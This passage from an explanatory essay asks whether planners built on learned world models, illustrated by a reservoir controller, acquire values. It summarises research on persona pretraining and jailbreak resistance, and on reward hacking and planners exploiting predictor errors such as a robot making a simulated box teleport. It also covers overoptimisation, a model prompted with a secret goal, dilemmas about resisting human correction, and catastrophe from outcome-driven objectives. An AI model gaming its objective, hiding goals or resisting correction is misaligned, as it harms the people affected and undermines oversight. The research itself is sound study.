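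A network trained on text, river levels and past gate positions would probably need similar examples. Operators' logs could provide some. An entry such as "opened the channel gate early because there were tents by the river" links a gate position to a reason for choosing it. Without such links, the network could learn to discuss floods from the text and to set gates from the numbers, and the character would influence only what it writes about floods.

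### Writing a character into the training data

Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's training data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) went further and had the desired character speak throughout the training data. They call this alignment "from token zero" because the character is present from the start of pretraining.

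The researchers began with 500 billion tokens of text, or about 500 million documents. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They selected all documents that scored 3 or more, together with an equal quantity of benign text, which came to 51.4 million documents. The classifier was often too severe. When another model checked 975 documents with the highest score, it judged 61% of them benign.

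A language model then wrote a reflection to insert at a random point in each selected document. It worked from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power, and had access only to the text before that point. The reflections were in the first person, responded to the preceding text and cited relevant articles. They averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. Each began with a special marker that was later also used to begin the Assistant's replies.

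The network learned to predict both the documents and the reflections. The researchers prevented it from using a reflection to predict the rest of the document, so the character's comments never served as evidence about what the author wrote next.

They trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second learned nothing from the documents marked as harmful. The third had reflections from the start, the fourth had them only in the final stage of pretraining, and the fifth had them in both places. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the character's voice.

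On 678 questions about which of four actions fits the constitution, where guessing would score 25%, the model with reflections from the start scored 66.7% and the ordinary model scored 55.2%. The model with reflections also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Its advantage over the other versions grew with scale, as the table shows in percentage points.

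| Advantage of reflections from the start | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, over the ordinary model | 2 | 18 |
| Dilemmas, over late reflections | 4 | 19 |
| Hard constitution questions, over the ordinary model | 6 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, over late reflections | 7 | 14 |

Late reflections were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests). All three versions with reflections resisted better than the two without, and those with late reflections did at least as well as the one with early reflections. General abilities and rates of needless refusal were broadly similar across versions.

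Tice and colleagues kept most of the benefit when they added documents only in the last tenth of training, whereas late reflections had a weak effect on the dilemmas. The two experiments used different texts, tests and model sizes, and neither shows why the results differ.

Pretraining alone did not produce the better behaviour. Before post-training, the early model led the ordinary one by only 2.8 points on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas, and chance could explain the lead on the constitution questions. The gains on the dilemmas depended on post-training replies that matched the character. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding. To check for carryover from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article. The early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the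 ordinary model never cited it.

The first-person voice also seemed to matter. In the smaller models, third-person reflections and plain summaries left scores on the constitution questions close to the ordinary model's. This is only weak evidence that the network learned a speaker as well as some rules, because even the standard method reached just 37% at that size.

Later training could undo part of the effect. After more training on chemistry material, every version did worse on constitution questions and dilemmas, though those with early reflections kept their lead. On one jailbreak test, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding a small number of the original safety examples to the chemistry material largely prevented the damage.

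The models were small. The researchers measured values from the probabilities the models assigned to written options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. Nobody has tested whether the character would persist when a model acts over a long period, or after heavy reinforcement learning. The dilemmas about resisting human correction were the one troubling exception, because the ordinary model behaved best in them.

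### From documents to water levels

Minder and colleagues tested their method only on models trained on text. They say only the web-text part of the data needs reflections, not the mathematics and code. A collection of river levels contains no web text, so several other things would have to be true for the method to work on it.

The reflections alone would be far too little text for the network to learn to write from. A hundred gauges that report every 15 minutes produce about 35 million readings in ten years. If each reading were one token and reflections took up the same 0.55% share, the network would see about 190,000 tokens of reflection, or 3,600 reflections. Developers would have to add a large body of other writing, which would bring in many more characters, or start from an existing language model.

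Whoever wrote the reflections would need to know what the numbers mean for people, and a rise from 2.4 to 3.2 metres doesn't show whether there is a village nearby. Developers could supply a map of the homes near each gauge, but they could leave the campsite off the map as easily as out of an objective. The network would then have to connect the reflections with its own estimate of the river, so that the character expressed concern when the water was dangerous and not merely when a certain number appeared.

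Finally, the character would need some control over the gates. In the original design, text that follows a reflection cannot draw on that reflection. With river data, the character's warning that people might drown would not change the next forecast, nor should it, because concern for the village should not lower the predicted water level. But if the data also contained gate positions, the reflection could not influence those either, so post-training would have to teach the character to choose them.

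### Records of earlier AIs

Developers may not have to invent every character. Marks and colleagues suggest that writing about earlier AI systems gradually creates a concept of an AI assistant that later models can build on. There is some evidence that models already draw on such material. Features that respond to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, or to computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when a language model talks to a user.

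The records also include bad examples. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning by mentioning a secret goal, the text it generated next described the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The researchers therefore favour adding accounts of AIs that behave admirably.

For a reservoir, the kind of record that survives matters. If an earlier assistant explained in a log that it held back water until the campers had left, the log describes a character who runs a reservoir well. A table of gate positions from an earlier planner contains only its choices, so a network that imitated them would not learn the reasons.

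### A courteous voice and a separate planner

The main objection to all these proposals is that a character that speaks for a system need not control it. Suppose the reservoir planner still uses w = 4, and engineers add a chat model that announces the planner's decisions. The planner compares three schedules. The figures for the mixed schedule assume that half the water does half the damage.

| Schedule | Houses flooded | Crops flooded | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 10 |
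|---|---|---|---|---|
| River gate only | 30 | 0 ha | 120 | 300 |
| Half through each gate | 15 | 100 ha | 160 | 250 |
| Channel gate only | 0 | 200 ha | 200 | 200 |

The planner picks the river gate, which will flood thirty houses. The Assistant apologises to the villagers, gives them the right time and tells them how to protect their furniture. If the engineers replaced the Assistant with a rude character, the villagers would get a worse message, but the flood would be the same. Swapping characters is a simple test of what a character controls, and here it controls only the announcement.

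The character-switching mechanism that Marks and colleagues describe could serve as the planner inside a single language model. Researchers would have to look for it there, whereas the reservoir's engineers installed their planner themselves and can inspect it.

They could give the Assistant a veto, but if it refuses every schedule that causes damage, both gates stay shut and the reservoir may overflow. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal works when the harm is in an output, such as dangerous instructions, but fails when the harm depends on whether an action exceeds the authority that people have granted. It proposes enforcing that authority at the point of action. For the reservoir, this could mean a separate control that stops anyone, including the Assistant, from opening the river gate without the operator's permission. The control would not determine which gate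 the operator should choose.

The engineers might instead let the Assistant choose between the two schedules that the planner's objective ranks highest. At w = 4, those flood 30 houses and 15 houses. An Assistant that wanted to spare the village would pick the second, without ever seeing a third schedule that floods no houses.

The Assistant has more control if it sets w. Suppose it talks to the villagers and farmers and chooses w = 10. The planner now sends all the water down the channel, so a change in the Assistant's character could change which gate opens. But the Assistant can express what it knows about the valley only through this one number. The planner still compares schedules by houses and hectares, which leaves out the campers.

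## Whether planning with a learned predictor magnifies flaws in the objective

LeCun and Byrnes disagree about how much a flaw in a planner's objective matters. LeCun's approach relies on engineers adding guardrails when they find mistakes, while Byrnes argues that search turns a small omission into a large harm.

A plan's score can be wrong for two reasons. The predictor may be wrong about what will happen, as when it forecasts 15 flooded houses and 30 would flood. The objective may also be wrong about what is good, as when it leaves out the campers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes both errors in the same mathematical form. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

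J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π),

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. Anyone who chose between the two by consulting the model would pick the worse one. Reward hacking has the same definition, except that the two values of J come from two reward functions in the same world.

The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, such a pair exists for every model that ranks some policies above others but doesn't match their true ranking exactly. But the theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find the pair, or that the loss would be large.

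### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Suppose n plans all have the same true value V, and the planner's score for plan i is

Sᵢ = V + σZᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the typical size of an error. No single score is biased. The planner takes the highest score, so on average it overrates its chosen plan by σ times the expected maximum of the draws. The maximum is below z only if every draw is, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, so

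E[max Zᵢ] = ∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that one draw falls below z. The integral is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It never exceeds √(2 ln n), so the overrating grows slowly even in a very long search. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. In its simplest example, with three equally good options, the overrating is 0.85.

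The effect can make the reservoir's safety certificate unreliable. The certificate assumed at most a 0.5% chance that the river would rise more than 0.2 metres above its forecast in a six-hour block. Normally distributed forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.078 metres meet this assumption. Suppose 1,000 schedules, which differ only in when the gates move, would all bring the river to 3.03 metres, just over the bank. The lowest forecast among them will be about 0.25 metres too low, or 2.78 metres. This is below the verifier's limit of 2.8 metres, so that schedule would pass.

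The error bound holds 99.5% of the time for a schedule fixed in advance. For the schedule the planner picks, it fails with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A verifier therefore needs a bound that covers every schedule the planner might consider.

The planner selects for errors in the objective in the same way. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, errors in the objective have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are independent. Their combined standard deviation is 5, so the best-scoring of 1,000 plans is overrated by 16.2 points on average. Divided in proportion to the variances, 10.4 of those points come from the predictor and 5.8 from the objective. With a perfect predictor, the plan would be overrated by only 9.7 points, all from the objective. Better forecasts therefore reduce the total overrating but make the planner select more strongly for errors in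 the objective.

So far the disappointment has done no harm, because every plan was equally good. When true values differ, search finds better plans as well as scores that are too high by chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for independent normal errors, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If true values and errors have equal variance, half the gain is real. More search still improves the result on average, though by less than the scores rise.

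Errors are rarely independent, however. All the gate schedules depend on the same storm and the same predictor. If the errors of any two schedules have a correlation of 0.9, the overrating for 1,000 schedules shrinks from 3.24 to about 1.02 standard deviations, because an error that affects every score equally can't change which schedule wins. But the objective's errors can correlate strongly with the scores. The objective counts the crops but not the campers, and water kept off the crops has to go down the river past the campers.

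Rare, very large errors are worse. Suppose one schedule in a thousand makes the predictor forecast a level two metres too low. A search of 10 schedules has a 1% chance of including one, and a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The planner will probably pick such a schedule whenever the search includes it, so searching more schedules can make the outcome worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that errors are independent of true values and have heavy tails, so extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. If the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, requiring ever higher scores eventually selects plans no better than average, whereas with light-tailed errors it selects ever better plans. They examine two reward models (networks trained to predict which answers people prefer) and find the scores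 mostly consistent with light tails. They warn that errors are probably not independent in practice and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

### Planners that exploit their predictors

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how longer search affects robot planners of LeCun's kind. The main planner used the same search method as V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the planner's current plan in a simulator.

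In a task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door into another room. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the world model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

The researchers tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The final plan lost between 14% and 68% of the solved problems in seven of them, and at most 8% in the other six.

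The researchers traced the failures in Wall to the training data. The recorded videos showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The world model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner found actions that exploited this mistake. The model's prediction error on held-out data was normal, so the usual check of a predictor's quality would not have revealed the problem. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%.

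*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model to grab a box. The robot learned that moving its hand into a lifting pose made the simulated box teleport into its grasp. In another case, the hand stayed far away and the box slid towards it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the model.

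*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-authored, explains that a planner chooses actions only to improve its objective, so it often proposes action sequences unlike any in the training data. The paper recommends training the world model on the sequences that planners produce.

Learning inside a predictor can also work well. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never played the game during training. A network learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the screen, and the agent then practised inside its predictions. A reward model, learned from records of events such as crafting a tool, scored the practice.

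Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes in the real game and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that imitated the same players, starting from a model pretrained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice against a learned predictor and a learned reward therefore improved performance, even over thousands of actions.

As a precaution, the researchers had not trained the predictor at that stage on the half of the training clips that showed players succeeding at a task, because this could have made it too optimistic. They had also penalised the agent for departing from a frozen copy of itself that imitated the human players.

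*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, by acting in the game itself. It could discover its predictor's mistakes by acting on them. That is acceptable in a game, but in a valley with a village the same approach could harm people.

### Overoptimisation of the objective

Experiments on errors in an objective need a true objective for comparison, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to reproduce its preferences. They then had a language model write n answers to each prompt and kept the one that a proxy rated highest.

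As n grew, the proxy's scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The quantity d² is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears entirely at twice that distance. The team fitted this curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results of searches up to 60,000. Independent normal errors would have reduced the gain without reversing it, so the proxies must have had errors of a more damaging kind.

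*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest achievable gain grew slowly with more feedback, roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain would require M⁴ comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

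All these results concern learned rewards for text. They are much more relevant to a cost network trained on people's ratings, like the one Byrnes imagined for LeCun's agent, than to a formula that counts houses. Learned rewards for physical scenes can also fail. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) shows world-model videos that received high scores even though the task in the video had failed.

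In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) remove prediction error by assuming an agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results.

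Marklund and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can reach a vast range of outcomes, nearly all of them close to worthless to people. This might describe a superintelligent agent with access to the whole economy, but a planner that controls two gates can reach few outcomes, and engineers could plausibly list the houses, crops and campsites downstream. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking were harmless and that engineers could usually fix the objective.

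### Penalties for uncertainty

Engineers can train several predictors and lower a plan's score when they disagree:

S′ = S − λu,

where u is the disagreement and λ its weight. If five predictors put tomorrow's river level between 2.7 and 2.9 metres, the penalty is small. If they range from 2.3 to 3.4, the planner looks for another schedule. Researchers use related methods in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from fixed records and can't test its ideas. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robots, reduces the influence of simulated movements that a second model judges to be hallucinated.

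Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the Wall task. The table shows how often the plan succeeded when the agent planned only once.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Full search | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Check that predicted movements match the planned actions | 76% |
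| Correct the training data | 82% |

In the matching check, a small network estimates the combined action that would connect two consecutive predicted states. The planner penalises plans whose actions differ from this estimate. The check works even if no one knows what is wrong with the data.

Disagreement among predictors is a weaker signal because predictors trained on the same faulty records can make the same mistake. None of these methods corrects the objective. When mud blocks the village gauge, five good predictors will all correctly forecast a reading of 2.1 metres, so the planner incurs no penalty for flooding the village.

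### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from the human players' recorded behaviour limits how far search can go. If the KL divergence from that behaviour is K, and the errors in the planner's ratings are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the argument that Aouad and colleagues use for rewards also shows that the planner overrates its choice by at most σ√(2K) on average, however many plans it considers. When K = 0.5, this limit is one standard deviation.

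Kwa and colleagues show that this protection fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose gate operators would choose a certain schedule once in a million storms, and the planner overrates it by 10,000 points. If a policy chooses that schedule 1% of the time, the error raises its average estimated score by 100 points. The policy's KL divergence from the operators' choices is only about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for always taking the better of two typical schedules. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

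When the penalty works, the planner copies whatever restraint the people in the records showed. If past operators kept the river below 2.5 metres in summer because of the tents, a planner that stays close to their choices will tend to avoid flooding the campers, even though campers appear in neither the objective nor the predictor. If the operators neglected other people, the planner will reproduce that neglect too.

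Natural records such as star positions contain no actions, so a planner built on a predictor of them has no recorded behaviour to stay close to. Engineers would have to record people operating the machine or choose some other reference, such as small random movements, which rarely do great harm but are also rarely useful.

### Choosing at random among good plans

A quantiliser draws plans from a reference distribution, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If one plan in a thousand has a disastrous forecasting error, a quantiliser with q = 10% picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, while a planner that takes the best of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. With independent normal errors, the quantiliser overrates its choice by about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 for the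 best-of-1,000 planner.

Quantilisation protects against harms that are rare in the reference distribution. If 5% of recorded schedules flooded the campsite, the guarantee with q = 10% allows up to a 50% chance that the chosen schedule floods it. A smaller q gives higher scores and less protection. The method also needs a reasonable distribution to draw from, which again is easy to get from gate records and hard to get from star positions.

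### Short horizons

Small prediction errors accumulate when a planner looks further ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon within which the model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the real ones. For ε = 1, the formula reduces to

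H = 1 + 1/√δ.

An error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The bound covers the worst case, so actual planners may be safe over longer horizons.

A short horizon also makes a planner ignore later consequences. A reservoir planner that looks six hours ahead gains nothing by making room for a storm due tomorrow. LeCun's critic is meant to account for outcomes beyond the horizon, but it is another learned function that search can exploit. A shorter horizon also doesn't protect the campers, who can be flooded within one step.

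### Replanning after each observation

A planner that observes the result of each step can correct many of its mistakes. On the Wall task, success rose from 39% to 88% when the agent could make a second plan, though part of the improvement came from stopping each search after 10 rounds. When a robot arm had to move a cube, replanning raised success from 64% to 70%, and adding the matching check raised it to 81%.

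This depends on the agent surviving its first mistake and noticing it. Once the river is over the bank, a better plan for the next six hours comes too late to save the houses. If the gauge is blocked, each new reading of 2.1 metres supports the plan that is flooding the village. A missing term in the objective produces no surprising observation, because the score matches the prediction.

### Results that would favour each side

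The corrected Wall data support LeCun's position on prediction errors, since fixing the predictor removed nearly all the harm from longer search. His case would be stronger if the same result held for large world models in places with people, and if true scores kept rising as search grew longer.

Byrnes worries about the harm a planner could cause even when its forecasts are right. Researchers could test this in an exact simulator, where prediction errors cannot occur, by giving a planner an objective that omits something people care about, then increasing the length of the search and the number of available actions. If the resulting harm soon levelled off, as it must with two gates, limiting what a planner can do would be a reasonable defence. If the harm kept growing with every new kind of action, the results would support Byrnes's worry with evidence from planners, which the games of the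 2010s could not provide.

The same simulator could test LeCun's method of correction. After each harmful plan, engineers who had not seen the simulator's true objective would add a guardrail and run the planner again. If LeCun is right, the harms will become rarer and milder with each round. If Byrnes is right, a sufficiently capable planner will instead keep finding plans that satisfy every guardrail and are just as harmful.

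## Whether objectives and scaffolding are the only sources of values

Engineers who want to know what a planner values will probably read its objective first, but the objective can mislead them. For example, if the reservoir predictor that forecast 15 flooded houses instead of 30 always halves the count, a planner that uses it with w = 10 makes the same choices as one with a perfect predictor and w = 5. Anyone watching the first planner would conclude that a house counts for five hectares of crops, although no engineer chose that number.

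A system's predictor can therefore make its behaviour favour some outcomes over others. That ordering might come from an accidental error like this one, from people whose conduct appears in the data, from the state people have left the world in, or from choices developers and users make outside the planner.

### People in physical records

Physical data differ greatly in how much they record of what people do.

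| Data | Human conduct in the record |
|---|---|
| Star surveys | Almost none, apart from satellite trails and the choice of where to point the telescope |
| Weather | The combined effects of billions of people, such as warmer cities |
| River gauges below an operated dam | The decisions of a few operators, mixed with the rain |
| Street video | Individual people walking, waiting, helping and stealing |
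| Battlefield sensors | People trying to kill, deceive or rescue one another |

GraphCast predicts the weather with little information about people. According to *GraphCast* (2022), its inputs besides the weather itself include a map of land and sea, the height of the ground, the position on the globe, the time of day and year, and the incoming sunlight, none of which marks cities. Human-caused warming affects the weather record, but no individual decision is visible in it.

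The water level at a gauge below a dam, by contrast, depends partly on people's decisions. It may rise on a dry evening because the power company has opened the turbines to meet demand from people cooking. It may stay below 2.5 metres all summer because the operator is trying to keep a campsite from flooding. A predictor that doesn't receive the gate positions has to infer these habits, and it might correctly forecast 2.4 metres for a heavy August storm. That forecast depends on the operator continuing to protect the campsite. If the owners conclude from years of such forecasts that the campsite is in no danger, and dismiss her, the next storm could flood it, because she was keeping the river low and the predictor had only learned the resulting pattern.

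Street video records people directly. *Are there humans in world models?* (Chatellier, 2026), a study from the French data protection authority, CNIL, examines the data that LeCun's kind of world model would need. These data include internet video, recordings of other agents acting, and possibly footage of daily life from smart glasses. Chatellier argues that such "sensory" data are by definition linked to a physical person. That is true of data from smart glasses and touch sensors on a hand, but hardly of data from sensors in a jet engine.

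Chatellier is mainly concerned with privacy. People may find it hard to have footage of themselves erased, some of those filmed are children, and European law requires developers to consider before training which personal data they need. Chatellier also notes that V-JEPA 2 can anticipate human actions, so some world models do represent people. These models don't necessarily acquire those people's values. V-JEPA 2-AC, for instance, had no penalty for pushing a hand off the table.

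Military data record highly purposeful behavior. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, describes drones that lose satellite positioning to jamming and fall back on estimating their position from their own motion or matching camera images to the terrain. A world model could give them a richer picture of their surroundings from onboard sensors alone. If developers trained a predictor on recordings from many such drones, the data would include columns of vehicles advancing, halting, scattering and doubling back. To forecast these movements well, the predictor might have to infer that one commander is cautious and that another's retreats are usually feints.

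Such a commander would be a character in a thin sense, because the predictor represents his traits to forecast what he does. But he is not the kind of helpful character that post-training selects in a language model. The sensors may record one person helping another, such as a medic dragging a wounded soldier behind a wall, but nobody in the data receives a request from a user and tries to fulfil it well. If a developer made the cautious commander more probable, the predictor would forecast cautious troop movements. Robots that carried out these movements would be careful with their own side but would still treat the other side as the enemy.

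The robots would have acquired the commander's values, just as an imitator trained on gate positions acquires some of the operators' values. A planner connected to the same predictor would learn from it only how people fight.

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents trained among simulated humans learned what those humans preferred, and that a classifier could recover the preferences from the agents' networks. A classifier that used the raw state of the environment did worse, scoring 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper adds that an agent won't learn human preferences if its environment contains no humans, real or simulated. It proposes extracting the preferences and using them as a new reward function, which would be unnecessary if the agents already pursued them.

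### What an intact vase implies

The condition of people's surroundings is also evidence of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) describe a woman, Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot can see that the vase is intact, although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she did not care about vases, she might well have broken it by now.

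The vase's survival can be strong evidence that Alice is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each time she crosses the room she has a 5% chance of breaking the vase if she is indifferent to it and a 0.1% chance if she is careful. The vase then has a 0.36 probability of surviving 20 crossings if she is indifferent and 0.98 if she is careful, so its survival multiplies the odds that she is careful by about 2.7. After 100 crossings, the factor is about 150. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it would look the same whether or not Alice minded stepping on it.

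Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP):

1. Describe each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s).
2. Assume that she usually chooses actions with a much higher expected reward, and chooses almost at random when little is at stake.
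3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories τ that could have led to the observed state s₀, which gives p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ).
4. Adjust θ to make the observed state more probable.
5. Add the resulting weights to those of the robot's instructions, with a factor λ to balance the two.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared RLSP with three other methods in small simulated rooms. One followed the instructions alone, one also penalised any change to the room's features, and the third, relative reachability, penalised actions that made other states harder to reach.

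| Test | Instructions alone | Penalise change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, as instructed | succeeds | partly | partly | succeeds |
| Keep the train powered without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
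| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The method that penalised change immediately broke the toy train to stop its position from changing. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position because it didn't help explain the state Alice had left the room in. RLSP also inferred tasks that nobody had set. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and from a running train with one battery missing that she wanted the train to run.

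RLSP did not learn to avoid the far-away vase because Alice had never had a reason to walk near it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. When the researchers withheld her starting position, the algorithm had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it then avoided the vase. The results also depended on how long RLSP assumed Alice had been acting. If the assumed time was too long, RLSP still learned what to avoid, but it inferred that she did not want apples much because she had picked only two in 100 steps.

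These rooms were simple enough for a computer to consider every possible history, and the researchers supplied the features and the rules by which the rooms change. The method in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) learns its own features and trains networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, though it still needs a simulator. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, it could infer roughly how the cheetah had got there and reproduce the skill.

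Lindner and colleagues point out that a state can't fully replace instructions. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is little evidence of how clean he would like it to be. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air, but RLSP would not infer this because no one put it there. For the same reason, it would not infer that people want the stars, or almost anything in GraphCast's data.

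The reservoir's valley contains evidence of this kind. Suppose people have built an embankment along the village and none along the farmland. Whoever paid for it apparently valued houses over crops, and an algorithm like RLSP might turn that into a rough estimate of w. The estimate would probably underrate the campers, because the state of a valley reflects the preferences of people with the money and power to change it. The campers have no embankment either, but they may have had no say in where it went, much as Bob has had no time to clean.

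The river predictor needs none of this to forecast water levels. Even if natural abstractions led it to represent what people want, the planner would not automatically use that representation. In RLSP, researchers assume that a person with preferences, Alice, shaped the room, then compute her weights and add them to the robot's objective. The preferences come from Alice and reach the robot through its scaffolding.

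### Data that developers leave out

Developers start making choices about harm before training, when they select the data. Evo 2, a DNA predictor from the Arc Institute and its partners, has up to 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA. DNA has no author or speakers. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They planned to release the model openly and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that make people ill.

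The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 predicts the sequences of the excluded viruses badly. The probabilities it assigns to proteins from human viruses don't correlate with how well those proteins function, though they do for bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to generate viral proteins with the model, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task may get around the exclusion.

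The decision to leave viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data clearly expresses a value, but Evo 2 does not hold that value. A person who disliked pandemics would refuse to help cause one but would help prevent one. Evo 2 can't help with either, because it can't tell which mutations make a human virus stronger and so can't warn anyone about them. Its makers acted on their preference by leaving a gap in the model's knowledge, and anyone with the missing sequences and enough computing power can start to fill it.

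According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the makers of the protein model ESM3-open also filtered out viral sequences, while the AlphaFold 3 web server blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. The AlphaFold restriction is part of the scaffolding because it limits which requests the service will fulfill. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model built to study viruses, and its developers kept the viruses in the data. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans.

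All these developers described what they did. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, notes that when a dataset is secret or under state control, outsiders may be unable to judge what a model trained on it can do. They also would not know what had been left out of the dataset.

### How much each error counts

A weather model predicts many quantities at once, and its developers have to decide how much an error in each should count. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) restates the loss used to train GraphCast. In simplified form, it is

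L = Σ λᵥ · average[a · q · (error / σᵥ)²],

where the sum runs over the variables v. The average covers all places and heights, a accounts for the area that each grid point represents, and q gives more weight to air near the ground. Dividing by σᵥ, the typical size of a six-hour change, puts temperatures and winds on the same scale.

The variable weight λ is 1 for each of six upper-air quantities and for temperature two metres above the ground. It is 0.1 for precipitation, sea-level pressure, and each of the two components of wind at ten metres. The weights add up to 7.4, so precipitation gets 1.4% of the total. On the common scale, a precipitation error has to be about 3.2 times as large as a temperature error to add the same amount to the loss. The people living below the reservoir would presumably have given precipitation more weight.

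Other developers give different reasons for their weights. *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting* (2023) gives more weight to variables near the ground because they have "the most societal impact", and *Sonny* (2026) gives nearly the same reason. For *AICON* (2026), an operational global model, the developers mostly wanted all the variables to contribute about equally to the loss after the first training step. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) also gives 1.0 to temperature near the ground and 0.1 to wind, so later researchers can adopt weights like GraphCast's without reconsidering how to choose them.

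In theory, a network with unlimited capacity and data would make the same forecasts under any positive loss weights. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes given the data, whether rain has a weight of 0.1 or 10.

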